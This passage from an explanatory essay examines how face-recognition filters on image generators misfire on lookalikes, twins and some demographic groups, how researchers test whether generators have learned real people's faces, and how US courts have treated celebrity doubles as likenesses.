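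The bigger worry is that a false match rate measured on random pairs understates how often similar people match. Suppose that one random pair in ten shares a sex and an age group, and that practically all false matches come from those pairs. The rate within a group is then ten times the overall rate, so an overall rate of one in a million means one in 100,000 within a group. If half of the 100,000 people in the gallery were young women, the filter would flag about 39% of generated images of young women. The share of all images flagged would rise if the gallery were full of entertainers and users mostly asked for attractive young people.

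Apple gives a similar warning about its one-in-a-million figure for Face ID, saying that the chance of a false match is higher for twins, siblings who look like the user, and children under 13.

### Strangers who look alike

Unrelated people can also look very alike. The Canadian photographer François Brunelle has spent years finding and photographing such pairs. For *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (2022), Joshi, Rigau and colleagues recruited 32 of his pairs and ran their photographs through three face-recognition programs. All three matched 16 of the pairs.

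The team analysed DNA from those 16 pairs. In nine of them, the two people also grouped together genetically and shared many common variants, including some in genes that affect the face. Lookalikes differed from each other in DNA methylation (chemical marks that influence which genes are active) and in the bacteria in their mouths. Some strangers therefore look alike partly because they happened to inherit similar variants, which is one reason to expect more false matches among people with shared ancestry.

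A company can't use the experiment to estimate how many of its users have a famous double, because Brunelle picked the pairs for their resemblance. The experiment does show that people and software can disagree about who looks alike, since a photographer thought all 32 pairs striking and the three programs agreed on only half. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* provides more direct evidence, comparing the similarity judgments of 177 people with those of ten face-recognition networks. People and networks tended to agree only loosely about which photographs of the same person looked most alike, and they disagreed sharply about pairs of different people.

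Every false match is a pair of different people, and viewers' judgments of who looks alike don't always fit a face network's scores. A filter will therefore block some pictures that look nothing like the public figure to viewers, and it will let some real lookalikes through. These differences seem to have limits, since the students in Argueta and colleagues' experiment did confuse the strangers whom ArcFace scored highest. But the students also relied on things that a face network mostly ignores, such as hairstyle. Several had trouble accepting two photographs as the same man when he had braids in one and a buzz cut in the other.

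### Twins

Identical twins are the extreme case. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on photographs of 698 pairs of twins, most of them taken at festivals for twins. They set each threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex would match. Five of the most accurate algorithms gave these results:

| Pair | False match rate |
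|---|---|
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |

The results for fraternal twins come from far fewer photographs, because nine in ten of the festival images showed identical twins. Fraternal twins who attend the festival may also look more alike than other fraternal twins.

Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms became more accurate on ordinary photographs without getting any better at separating twins. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because photographs of identical twins score almost as high against each other as two photographs of the same person. Skin texture might tell twins apart in a sharp photograph, but many networks shrink the picture before processing it. An image generator has probably made up much of the skin texture in its pictures anyway.

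Grother still lists twins and siblings among the cases where people may do better than software, but *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* reports that a deep network beat people at identifying twins photographed from different angles. These findings can be compatible, because a network can rank pairs well by consistently scoring a woman's own photographs slightly above her twin's, even when both scores are far above any threshold a filter could use.

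If Beth, the twin from the first section, became famous and was added to the gallery, the filter would block nearly every recognisable picture that Ann made of herself. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, according to Grother's figures. If the same rate holds for public figures, a gallery of 100,000 Americans would include around 700 people with an identical twin.

### Who would bear the wrongful blocks

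In 2019, US government tests found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. Grother notes that most algorithms submitted since then still show demographic differences, though their size varies greatly.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using one threshold for everyone. The threshold gives an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. Grother gives results for one algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in 2023. Its false match rate was about one in 16,000 for men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

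Suppose a gallery contained 100 people from each of these groups. By the gallery formula, false matches within each group would cause the filter to flag 0.6% of invented young Polish men, 39% of invented young Kenyan women and 75% of invented older Nigerian women. A company would use a stricter threshold for a search, which would lower all three figures, but it would have to check whether the gap between the groups had closed.

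NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy and finds them even in pristine portraits, so poor photography does not explain the gap between groups. Poor photography causes false non-matches, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin. An algorithm can also give higher scores to everyone in a group that is rare in its training data. According to Grother, some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can reduce at least part of the gap.

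The burden also depends on who is in the gallery. Grother gives an example of a gallery of 100,000 people, with 20,000 from group A and 80,000 from group B. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between two people from group A, one in 10 million between two people from group B, and zero between people from different groups. If 1,000 people from each group pass the camera, the system makes about 200 false matches for group A and 8 for group B, although group A is the minority in the gallery.

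Differences of this size occur in practice. Grother reports that, in a test of searches, one algorithm raised a false alarm for about one in 16 East Asian women who were not in the gallery, compared with about one in 1,300 Eastern European men. The test used a single threshold for everyone, chosen so that Eastern European women would set off a false alarm about once in 500 searches.

A gallery of mostly American and European celebrities would therefore cause fewer wrongful blocks for older Nigerian women than their false match rate suggests, because it would contain few people like them. But it would fail to protect Nigerian actresses. Adding them would protect more people from fakes but block more innocent pictures of Nigerian women, unless the company first found software with a smaller gap. Either way, women would probably bear more of the blocks than men, since most algorithms confuse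 them more often and they make up a large share of the entertainers a company would want to protect.

### Whether generators drift towards famous faces

The calculations so far assume that an invented face is no more likely to resemble a celebrity than any other person, but some users suspect that it is. In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a writer describes generating characters for stories. She uploaded a photograph of a friend, taken from behind, and asked Gemini to turn the woman around and give her a face. She thought the result looked like Jennifer Lawrence, and for a while Gemini refused to edit it further. She complained that Gemini should not have made such faces if it was going to reject them.

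One commenter in the thread suggests that the training data may contain many photographs of celebrities, so a request for a "beautiful woman" often produces a face like a famous actor's, which sets off the deepfake filter. The commenter recommends asking for mixed ancestry and specific facial imperfections.

The thread is weak evidence for any of this. The writer had asked Gemini whether her characters looked like someone famous, which encourages it to name a celebrity. Gemini kept mentioning Lawrence, even for a character with dark skin, so the name may come from how it answers that question rather than from the faces. The error messages gave only vague reasons, such as "Safety" or "Other", and nobody in the thread established that a resemblance had caused the refusals.

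Nobody appears to have measured the drift toward famous faces directly. HiDream's portraits often matched one another, but that doesn't show that they resemble anyone famous. Alper and colleagues observed that image generators given an unfamiliar name often produce a plausible face based on the background the name suggests, so they don't always default to a celebrity. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, reproduced real people from prompts that named nobody, such as descriptions of T-shirts, but these were people in product photographs, not film stars.

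A proper test of whether a generator drifts towards famous faces would produce several thousand portraits from prompts such as "attractive woman, about thirty" and compare each with two galleries of equal size, one of film stars and one of unknown women of the same age and ancestry whom viewers had rated equally attractive. If the portraits came closer to the stars, the generator would be drifting. If they came equally close to both, they would resemble the stars only because many stars have the kind of face that people ask for. Without matching for attractiveness, almost any generator would seem to drift.

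### The user who looks like a star

A teacher who looks like the film star might upload a photograph of herself and ask for a picture of herself in a spacesuit. If the filter matches the result to the star in the gallery and blocks it, the teacher has a strong complaint. She is the person in the picture, both by the origin account and by her own intention, and she obviously consents. The rule exists to give people control over pictures of themselves, but the filter has taken that control from her to protect someone who isn't in the picture.

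The teacher is much worse off than a user whose invented character gets blocked, because that user can ask for another face. If each new face has a 9.5% chance of a false match, the chance of two blocks in a row is less than 1%, unless the generator keeps drawing similar faces. The teacher always has the same face, so most of her attempts will fail, and a different prompt or a better photograph may not help.

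There may also be many people like her. The gallery formula applies to real users as well as invented faces, so with 100,000 public figures and a false match rate of one in a million, up to about one user in ten would match somebody. With 5,000 public figures, the share falls to one in 200. Many of the users who match would score close to the threshold and get some of their pictures through.

One wrongful block does less harm than one fake, as a company might point out in defending its filter. The teacher loses a picture of herself in a spacesuit, whereas the star might appear in a pornographic video or an advertisement for a fraudulent investment. But a filter can wrongly block many images for each fake it stops.

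In an invented example, users make a million pictures of realistic faces, and 1,000 of them are unauthorised fakes of people in the gallery. The filter catches 950 of the fakes. With 100,000 people in the gallery, it also blocks about 95,000 harmless pictures, or 100 for every fake it catches. The reply then works only if letting a fake through is at least 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. If the gallery holds only the 5,000 most famous people, and they attract nearly all of the fakes, the filter wrongly blocks only about five pictures for every fake it catches.

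A factor of 100 is easy to accept for sexual images or fraud, but hard to accept for an image of a woman reading on a train. The reply therefore works when the content would do serious damage if it did show the star, or when the gallery is small. It also works better for invented characters than for the teacher, because adding up the harms hides that the same few people bear them repeatedly. For harmless content, the company would do better to let the matched image through, or at least to ask for more evidence before blocking it.

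The rest of the gallery can provide further evidence. A search always returns somebody as the closest match, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) explains that the similarity score alone doesn't reliably show whether that person is the one in the picture. If the gallery holds several photographs of each person, the filter can check where the others rank. When the picture shows the star, her other photographs should also come near the top, whereas a chance match may depend on a single photograph. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) found that agreement among the top results was a better guide than a score threshold. Those tests used police photographs of real men, so the method still needs testing on generated faces. It would also help the invented characters more than the teacher, who may well resemble the star in every photograph.

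A way to prove that the uploaded photograph is hers would help the teacher. The company could ask her for a live selfie, compare it with the upload, and then allow ordinary pictures made from that photograph even when they match the star. Ann could use the same check, since the company only needs to know that she is the person who uploaded her picture and doesn't have to tell her apart from Beth.

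The drawback is that a lookalike who passes the check could make convincing pictures of "the star" endorsing a car. Courts have sometimes restricted how lookalikes may use their own faces in advertising, but the selfie would be genuine, and a face comparison could not distinguish that advertisement from the picture in the spacesuit.

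## Faces a model has learned and faces it invents

A live selfie can tie the teacher to her own photograph, but the woman on the train doesn't exist, so she can't take one. Her face may match the film star's because the generator learned the star's face from photographs, or by accident, since a program that invents millions of faces will sometimes produce one close to a celebrity's. The picture could look the same either way, so researchers need more than one picture to tell the two cases apart. They look at what the generator draws when it runs again, at its training data, and at how often real strangers match the same photographs.

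A *learned identity* is a real person's face that a generator can reproduce because it was trained on images of that person. An invented face is not that of any particular person, and Alper and colleagues call generating such faces *fabrication*.

### Real names and altered names

The simplest way to tell whether a generator has learned someone's face is to prompt it with that person's name. Alper and colleagues did this for the 1,269 public figures in NAMESAKES, using four open generators from 2023 and 2024: SDXL-Base, SDXL-Turbo, Flux1-Dev and Flux1-Schnell. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are *distilled* versions, which need fewer steps to make an image.

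The team sorted about 190,000 English Wikipedia biographies by page views and sampled evenly across the levels of fame. Most people with a Wikipedia page are obscure, so a random sample would have contained few faces that any generator had learned. The names range from Shakira, whose page had roughly 100,000 views on the day the team used, to Remo Ruffini, whose page had about ten.

They also gave each person an altered name. A program replaced each part of the real name with the most similarly spelled name starting with the same letter, so Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster and Idris Elba became Idrus Elga. None of the altered names belonged to anyone among the 190,000. An altered name usually gives the generator similar hints about sex and ancestry, but the generator has almost certainly not learned a face for it.

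For the real names, the team could compare the generated pictures with the person's Wikipedia photograph. They call the average score *reference similarity*. With e_gt for the photograph's embedding and e₁ to e_k for those of the k generated pictures, it is:

s_gt = (1/k) Σ eᵢ · e_gt

Reference similarity rose with fame on all four generators, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53. Even at the highest correlation, fame accounts for only about 28% of the variation, so a company could not use page views alone to decide which faces its generator has learned. Similarity also varied by generator. For the actress Casey Wilson, it was above 0.37 on the two SDXL models and below 0.07 on the two Flux models. Users have speculated online that Flux's developers rewrote captions or removed names from the training data, but nobody has confirmed this.

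### Testing without a photograph

Someone may want to know whether a generator can draw her without uploading the photograph needed to measure reference similarity. Alper and colleagues therefore tried to predict reference similarity from the generated pictures alone.

Their main measure is *dispersion*, which is how far the pictures for one name scatter around their average embedding ē:

δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

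If the generator has learned the face, it should draw much the same person each time, and δ should be small. The embeddings all have length 1, so for four pictures the formula reduces to 0.75 × (1 − c), where c is the average cosine between pairs of pictures. Four identical faces give 0, and four faces with no similarity give 0.75. On SDXL-Base, δ averaged 0.58 for the altered names, so two pictures of the same altered name, such as "Jolie Fuster", had an average cosine of only about 0.23.

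A generator with little variety can fool this measure by drawing the same stranger four times. The team therefore added *centroid similarity*. They rescaled each name's average embedding to length 1, wrote it as ê, and found the closest such average ê′ belonging to any other name:

s_cen = max (ê · ê′)

Given an unfamiliar name, a model tends to generate a stock face that it also generates for other unfamiliar names, so s_cen is high. A learned face should appear only under its own name.

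The second measure, centroid similarity, helped most with the less varied generators. Adding it to dispersion raised the share of variation in reference similarity that the measures explained from 14% to 33% on Flux1-Schnell, but only from 55% to 58% on SDXL-Base.

The team also used both measures to sort real names from altered ones. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real name looks more "learned" than a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

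| Generator | Variation in reference similarity explained | AUC, all names | AUC, better-known half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 |

For the least famous tenth of the names, the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.56. This is the desired result, because a generator that has never learned Ruffini's face should treat his name like an invented one.

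The method works well for surveying many names but much less well for judging a single one. Even on SDXL-Base, about 17% of the names it classed as real were altered ones, and Alper and colleagues advise against relying on it alone for any one person. It also can't distinguish between people who share a name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan and the machine-learning researcher.

Accuracy also varies between groups. On Flux1-Dev, the two measures explained 44% of the variation in reference similarity for men and 15% for women. Reference similarity itself matches human judgment better for some groups than others. When people rated how closely SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled photographs of those celebrities, the ratings correlated with reference similarity at 0.74 for White faces but only 0.36 for Asian faces. Nearly three quarters of the people in NAMESAKES are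 White, so the overall figures mostly describe how well the method works for White people.

The woman on the train presents a more basic difficulty because her prompt contained no name. A company could adapt the idea by running the same prompt several hundred times with different random starting points. If the star's face kept appearing, chance would be a poor explanation. But the generator might give most dark-haired women of thirty the same stock face, which could resemble the star's without coming from her photographs.

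### How many photographs it takes

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked how many images of a person a generator must train on before it can produce recognisable pictures of that person when prompted with their name. They called this number the *imitation threshold*.

The direct way to find it would be to train the same generator repeatedly with different numbers of photographs of one person, which the team estimated could cost $10 million. They compared different people within a single trained generator instead, using 400 celebrities and 400 politicians:

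1. They searched the captions of the training images for each name and used face recognition to discard images in which the person did not appear. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or artist actually showed that person or the artist's work.
2. They generated 1,000 pictures of each person from five different prompts.
3. They averaged the cosine similarity between the generated faces and the person's training photographs.
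4. They lined people up by number of training images and used a statistical method to find where the average similarity first jumped.

The jump came at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1, and at 527 and 369 in version 2.1, which was trained on a larger collection. The team suggests that fewer images are enough for politicians because more of their photographs show them alone.

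Fifteen people then rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below, and their judgments agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. The final version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), covers four generators and puts the threshold for faces and art styles at 200 to 700 images.

These thresholds are less exact than they look. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards Interpretable and Robust ML Systems*, Verma (2025) recalculated them 1,000 times on subsets of the people. The celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 averaged 399 and typically varied by about 85 either way.

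The dissertation also describes a more direct check. Verma took ten politicians who became well known after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, among them Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy, and trained the generator further on growing numbers of their photographs. Average similarity rose like this:

| Photographs of each politician | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
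| 250 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 700 | 0.36 |

Politicians above the original threshold of 234 photographs had an average similarity score of 0.26, and the new ones reached that score at 250, so Verma takes the experiment as confirmation. It does support the rough size of the estimate, but similarity rises throughout the table, with no jump at 250. The "threshold" is just the number of photographs at which similarity reaches a chosen score, and someone with 200 photographs in the training data is only slightly harder to imitate than someone with 250.

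Stable Diffusion can imitate individual people much better or worse than their image counts would suggest. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, yet the model imitated her much better than it did others with similar counts, because another 12,177 images were captioned "Thandie Newton". It imitated Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 images, because only six of them showed her alone.

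The reliance on captions matters more for the woman on the train. To check it, Verma searched 100,000 random training images for the faces of ten very famous people and found 120 matches, but only six were in images whose captions named the person. Verma regards the loss as small because the other 114 faces are a tiny share of the 100,000 images. But they are 95% of the matches, so unless many of those were false, relying on captions misses nearly all the pictures of those ten people.

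Counting only captioned photographs makes sense for predicting whether typing a name will produce a face, since a generator can hardly learn to connect the two from photographs that lack the name. But it could still learn the face from those photographs. The user on the train typed no name, so the star's face could have come from training even if the count of captioned photographs is low.

A low count of someone's images in the training data does not protect them from deliberate copying. The thresholds apply to a generator's original training on billions of images, but methods such as DreamBooth can adapt a trained generator to one person using very few photographs. Outsiders also can't repeat the count on most current commercial generators, because the companies don't fully disclose their training data. That is a major reason to use tests like Alper and colleagues', which need only the generator's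 output.

### Generators that take no names

Some generators produce only faces and accept no written prompt. For several years a popular website, This Person Does Not Exist, showed visitors such faces as if each were entirely new. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, showed that these faces may not be entirely new. These generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a second network that tries to tell their pictures from real photographs.

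The researchers trained GANs on known groups of people, then tried to identify each group's members from the output. They generated about 17,000 faces, an average of two for each of 8,631 candidates. Using a recognition network trained on other photographs of the candidates, they assigned each face to the candidate it most resembled. They suspected anyone assigned more than 20 faces of being in the training group. The evidence was therefore repeated resemblance to the same person, with any single close resemblance counting for very little.

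With StyleGAN, the better of the two generators they tried, they got these results:

| People in the training set | Suspects who really were in it | Same figure from guessing | Training-set members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 0.3% | 57% |
| 111 | 70% | 1.3% | 37% |
| 220 | 76% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 440 | 43% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 14% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

Each person contributed about 350 photographs, so the rows differ mainly in the number of people. With 880 people, the method did little better than chance.

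Training on more people did not protect those with an unusually large share of the photographs. In another run, Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. They found that 56% of the suspects were among the 80, compared with under 1% from guessing. A film star in a collection of web images is in much the same position as those 80 people.

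Chen and colleagues got a more reassuring result from the rare-disease generator they tested for FaceKit. At a threshold where 1% of held-out photographs of real strangers matched a training patient, only 0.13% to 0.17% of the 4,746 generated faces did. That is six to eight faces, compared with about 47 at the strangers' rate. The generated faces still matched less often than the strangers when the team loosened the threshold until 20% of the strangers matched.

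The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues' generator trained on 2,547 patients with an average of 1.4 photographs each, so no patient dominated the collection the way 80 people dominated Webster's. The team found no link between the number of patients with a syndrome and how close its generated faces came to the training set, though the four smallest groups were too small to rule one out.

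However, part of the low match rate may be unrelated to privacy. Chen and colleagues found that recognition networks place generated faces, as a group, noticeably apart from real photographs. The held-out pictures are real photographs like the training pictures, which may make them more likely than generated faces to register as close matches. The team also had to test a substitute generator, because the one it distributes was trained on all the photographs, leaving no held-out faces for comparison. Even with a low average match rate, any one of the six to eight faces that did match might be a good likeness of a real child.

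### What learning proves about one picture

This evidence concerns what a generator can do or tends to do. Even if Alper and colleagues' method showed that a generator had learned the film star's face, the woman on the train could still resemble her by accident, because the same generator can also invent a stranger who looks like the star.

Newall's causal test, applied to the train picture, is whether the face would have come out differently without the star's photographs. This is probably too easy to pass, because removing any large batch of photographs before training, even photographs of somebody else, might change the face a little. A better test is whether removing the star's photographs would make the resemblance disappear. Verma's experiment with the ten politicians is similar, since it compares one generator before and after it learns a person's face, but it measures averages over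 many pictures whose prompts named the person.

If a company did establish that the resemblance came from the star's photographs, the origin account would treat this as strong evidence that the picture depicts her. It would not be conclusive, because every invented face is derived in part from the real faces in the training data, and nobody thinks that it depicts all of them. A generator can also depict someone whose face it never learned. The one that put Ann on the beach had probably never been trained on photos of her, but her friend's upload was enough to make the result a picture of her.

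An invented face can also mislead people when it is posted under a real person's name. A user might ask for a police mugshot of a local councillor whose face the generator never learned, get a picture of a plausible woman of about the right age, and post it with the councillor's name underneath. A filter that compares faces would find no match, and people who know the councillor would see that it isn't her, but voters who have never seen her might believe it is.

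An accidental match can do just as much damage. If a generator invents a woman for a pornographic scene and she happens to look exactly like the dentist from the book cover, the dentist's patients will not care whether the dentist's photographs were in the training data, and learning that they weren't would not help the dentist much.

Where the face came from does affect how often the harm can happen and what the company can do about it. Once a generator has learned the star's face, anyone who types her name can put her in as many scenes as they like. The company can block her name or remove her photographs before it trains the next version. For the dentist, the company has no name to block or photographs to remove. Her double may appear only once, but a user who likes the face can upload that picture and ask for more.

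## When courts treat a lookalike as a likeness

Advertisers hired doubles of famous people long before image generators existed. In the early 1980s, a Los Angeles agency called Ron Smith Celebrity Look-Alikes supplied them. Some of the celebrities sued, and judges had to decide when a double's face in an advertisement counts as the celebrity's likeness.

Most of these lawsuits relied on the *right of publicity*, which protects a person's identity against unauthorised commercial use. There is no federal right of publicity, but Beebe (2016), in *Trademark Law*, counted 31 states that recognised one, some by statute, some through judges' decisions and eight through both. At that time the right ended at death in New York, where it grew out of privacy law, but lasted another 70 years in California, which treated it as property. States also differ in what they protect. New York's 1903 statute barred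 the use of a living person's "name, portrait or picture" for advertising or trade without written consent. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages*, adds voice and likeness. In law, a *likeness* is a visual image that counts as a representation of a particular person. People can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and misleading advertising, if an advertisement falsely presents them as endorsing a product.

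### A double among real celebrities

In 1983 the fashion company Christian Dior ran a series of advertisements about an imaginary trio called the Diors, two of whom get married. Three real celebrities attend the wedding: the actress Ruth Gordon, the television personality Gene Shalit and the model Shari Belafonte. The woman behind Gordon and Shalit appears to be Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, the former First Lady, but is Barbara Reynolds, a congressman's appointments secretary. Onassis had never let anyone use her name or picture to sell a product, and the advertisers knew she was unlikely to agree, so they asked Ron Smith's agency for someone who could pass for her.

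The advertisement didn't name Onassis. Dior and the other defendants argued that a photograph of Reynolds was a picture of Reynolds, which Newall's rule for photographs also implies. In *Dior Suit*, Greenfield (1984), a New York trial judge, grants that a photograph may depict only the person in front of the lens. But Greenfield read "portrait or picture" more broadly, to include a close and purposeful resemblance that conveys who someone is. New York courts had already applied the words to a drawing of the boxer Muhammad Ali, a mannequin modelled on a woman, and a film in which an actor played a real ship's wireless operator. If an advertiser could not use a sketch of Onassis, Greenfield saw no reason to let it achieve the same result with a double.

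Greenfield's test was the overall impression. Small differences between the two women's faces didn't matter, just as they don't matter in a caricature that people recognise at once. Styling mattered a good deal, because Reynolds looked like Onassis only with the right makeup, hair, accessories and expression. The real celebrities in the photograph also mattered, because they made it easier to believe that Onassis had come too. The photograph included a man chosen to resemble Charles de Gaulle, but it showed only part of his nose and chin, and Greenfield remarked that he was not readily recognisable.

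Onassis won a preliminary injunction, which is an order that applies while a case continues, and an appeals court affirmed it in 1985.

### The customer at the video shop

Ron Smith's agency also represented Phil Boroff, an actor and director who looked like Woody Allen. National Video, a chain of rental shops, photographed Boroff for an advertisement. He stood at a shop counter with tousled hair and heavy black glasses, holding up the chain's V.I.P. card. Cassettes of two of Allen's films lay beside Boroff, and a shop assistant seemed to gasp at meeting a celebrity. In the headline, National Video promised to make customers "feel like a star". Allen sued National Video, Smith and Boroff.

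The defendants admitted that they used Boroff because he resembled Allen. They said the photograph showed a devoted fan who had copied his idol's appearance, and that the joke was that the assistant believed him.

In *Allen v. National Video, Inc.* (1985), Constance Baker Motley, chief judge of the federal trial court in Manhattan, described the question of when one person's face legally becomes another's under New York's statute as "almost metaphysical". She distinguished Boroff from a drawing or a mannequin. A drawing exists only to represent something, so it is a portrait of its subject if viewers recognise that subject, whereas Boroff is a person with a right to his own face.

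For that reason she set a higher standard for lookalikes. When a photograph undoubtedly shows the person suing, it is enough that some people can identify her. For the photograph of Boroff to count as a picture of Allen, most people who could identify a real photograph of Allen would have to be likely to mistake it for one. Motley doubted that she could decide this without a jury. Boroff had larger eyebrows and a wider face, and his hair and expression matched Allen's early comedies, not the more serious image Allen had projected in recent years. She didn't find the story about the fan very persuasive, but she couldn't rule out that a reasonable jury would accept it.

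So she left that claim undecided and ruled for Allen under the Lanham Act, where he only had to show that consumers were likely to be confused about whether he endorsed National Video or had some other involvement with it. Motley borrowed six factors from trademark law:

1. Allen's name and face were very well known.
2. Boroff resembled him strongly.
3. The advertisement was meant for people who watch films, who were also Allen's audience.
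4. Allen had no evidence of actual confusion that Motley would accept, because he produced his survey too late for the other side to answer it, but he didn't need any to get an injunction.
5. Readers of a video magazine knew more about films than most people, though many could still make the mistake at a glance.
6. The defendants may not have meant to deceive anyone, but they had happily risked it for commercial gain.

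One version of the advertisement carried a disclaimer in tiny print saying that Ron Smith's agency had supplied a celebrity double. Motley held that this was inadequate, partly because most readers would miss it. Even a reader who noticed it could still think Allen had approved the advertisement, since the disclaimer didn't say that he had nothing to do with National Video.

Allen sued over another lookalike advertisement a few years later. In *Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc.* (1988), the Southern District of New York again ruled for him under the Lanham Act and again did not decide his claim under New York's privacy statute.

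### Two robots in an airport bar

George Wendt and John Ratzenberger played Norm and Cliff, two regular customers in the television comedy *Cheers*. Paramount, which owned the characters, licensed Host International to put robotic versions of them in *Cheers* bars at airports. The actors sued under California's right of publicity and the Lanham Act.

The trial judge dismissed the case twice. After the first appeal, he had to compare the robots with the actors without considering the bar setting, so he inspected the robots in court. CaseBriefsCo's *Wendt v. Host International, Inc* quotes his finding that there was no similarity at all, except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier than the other. He said the facial features were "totally different".

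The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed in 1997. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Thinking About George Wendt, Actor and Advertising Law Icon* explains that the court left it to a jury to decide whether the robots infringed the actors' rights. The appeals judges thought a jury could reasonably find a likeness and could consider caricature and impressionistic resemblance as well as exact copying, but they did not hold that the robots were likenesses. Judges who examined the same case disagreed about whether a reasonable person might see the actors in the figures, which is some reason to distrust any single reviewer's judgment in a close case.

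Host and Paramount also argued that the robots represented the fictional characters Norm and Cliff. The judges replied that an actor doesn't lose control over commercial use of his likeness by playing a character. This creates an awkward conflict of rights. Connor points out in *It's a Little Known Fact* that Paramount had a valid copyright in the characters, while the actors had valid rights in their likenesses in those roles. A picture of Norm that looks nothing like Wendt might not be recognisable as Norm.

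In 1999, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*. Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent began "Robots again", as Calo (2009) recounts in *A Short Tour Of Robot Case Law*. In the earlier robot case, *White v. Samsung*, the same court had held that a robot in a wig and gown was not the game-show hostess Vanna White's likeness, though it let her sue on another ground. In *Wendt*, Kozinski objected that actors could now block uses of a character that the copyright owner had permitted. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2000, according to Hilden (2000) in *A Man and His Animatronic Robot*.

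### A pitcher without a recognisable face

In February 1994 *Sports Illustrated* carried an advertisement for Killian's Red, a beer made by Coors. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Remember That Time Don Newcombe Took on Coors Over That Killian's Red* (2019) describes the advertisement's drawing of an old-fashioned baseball game, with a pitcher winding up to throw and a single infielder behind him. Don Newcombe, a retired pitcher and recovering alcoholic, recognised himself in the pitcher, as did his family and former teammates. The advertisement didn't name him, and nobody could have identified him from the face.

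Coors acknowledged that the artist had worked from a newspaper photograph of Newcombe at the 1949 World Series. According to Libation Law Blog's *Don Newcombe and the Beer Ad That Didn’t Need His Name* (2019), the drawing kept the stance, the proportions and even the creases in the uniform. The artist recoloured the cap and changed the shirt number from 36 to 39.

The company mainly argued that the pitcher was generic and could have been any of the thousands of men who have thrown a baseball. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in a 1998 opinion by Chief Judge Hug, because the record contained photographs of other pitchers winding up and none of them stood the way Newcombe did. The judges allowed that his stance might turn out to be common, but they had no evidence that it was.

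Comparing the drawing with other pitchers was a sensible way to test the claim that it was generic. From the drawing and the photograph alone, the judges could see that the two were close, but not whether another pitcher would have been just as close. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared synthetic faces with the resemblance between real strangers for the same reason. The judges' sample was small, though, and they did not know how many matching stances an exhaustive search would have found.

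As in *Wendt*, the appeals court decided only that a jury could find for Newcombe. No jury considered the case. The parties agreed to dismiss it in October 1998, according to FanGraphs' *Don Newcombe and His Likeness*. The article suggests that Coors paid him, though newspapers reported no settlement figure.

### Two characters in a computer game

Take-Two, the publisher of the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V*, succeeded with the defence that had failed for Coors. The actress Lindsay Lohan complained about Lacey Jonas, a famous young woman in the game who asks the player to help her escape from photographers. She also objected to two pieces of artwork, one of a blonde woman in a red bikini taking a selfie and making a V sign, and the other of a police officer frisking a blonde woman.

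New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against Lohan in March 2018. It held that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" under the 1903 statute, but the judges saw only a generic young woman in these images, with no physical features that would identify her as Lohan. They thought this clear enough to dismiss the case without a trial.

Karen Gravano, who appeared on the reality show *Mob Wives*, lost a companion case on the same day. Her father was a Mafia underboss who became a government witness. The game includes a mobster's daughter named Andrea Bottino, whose father also cooperates with the authorities and doesn't want her on a reality show. These parallels were much more specific than any Lohan could point to, but they were biographical, and the court found that the character was not recognisable as Gravano. In an older New York case that Greenfield discusses,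 a novelist gave a real person's experiences to a character with a different name. He also won, because the court held that he had not used the person's name, portrait or picture.

The character in Lohan's case and the pitcher in Newcombe's are both types, a young celebrity and an old-time ballplayer. Unlike Lohan, Newcombe could show a specific source photograph and a detail that no other pitcher in evidence shared. Fair hair, a bikini and a V sign would fit a great many women, and each added feature of this kind rules out few of them when the features tend to occur together.

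### How much resemblance was enough

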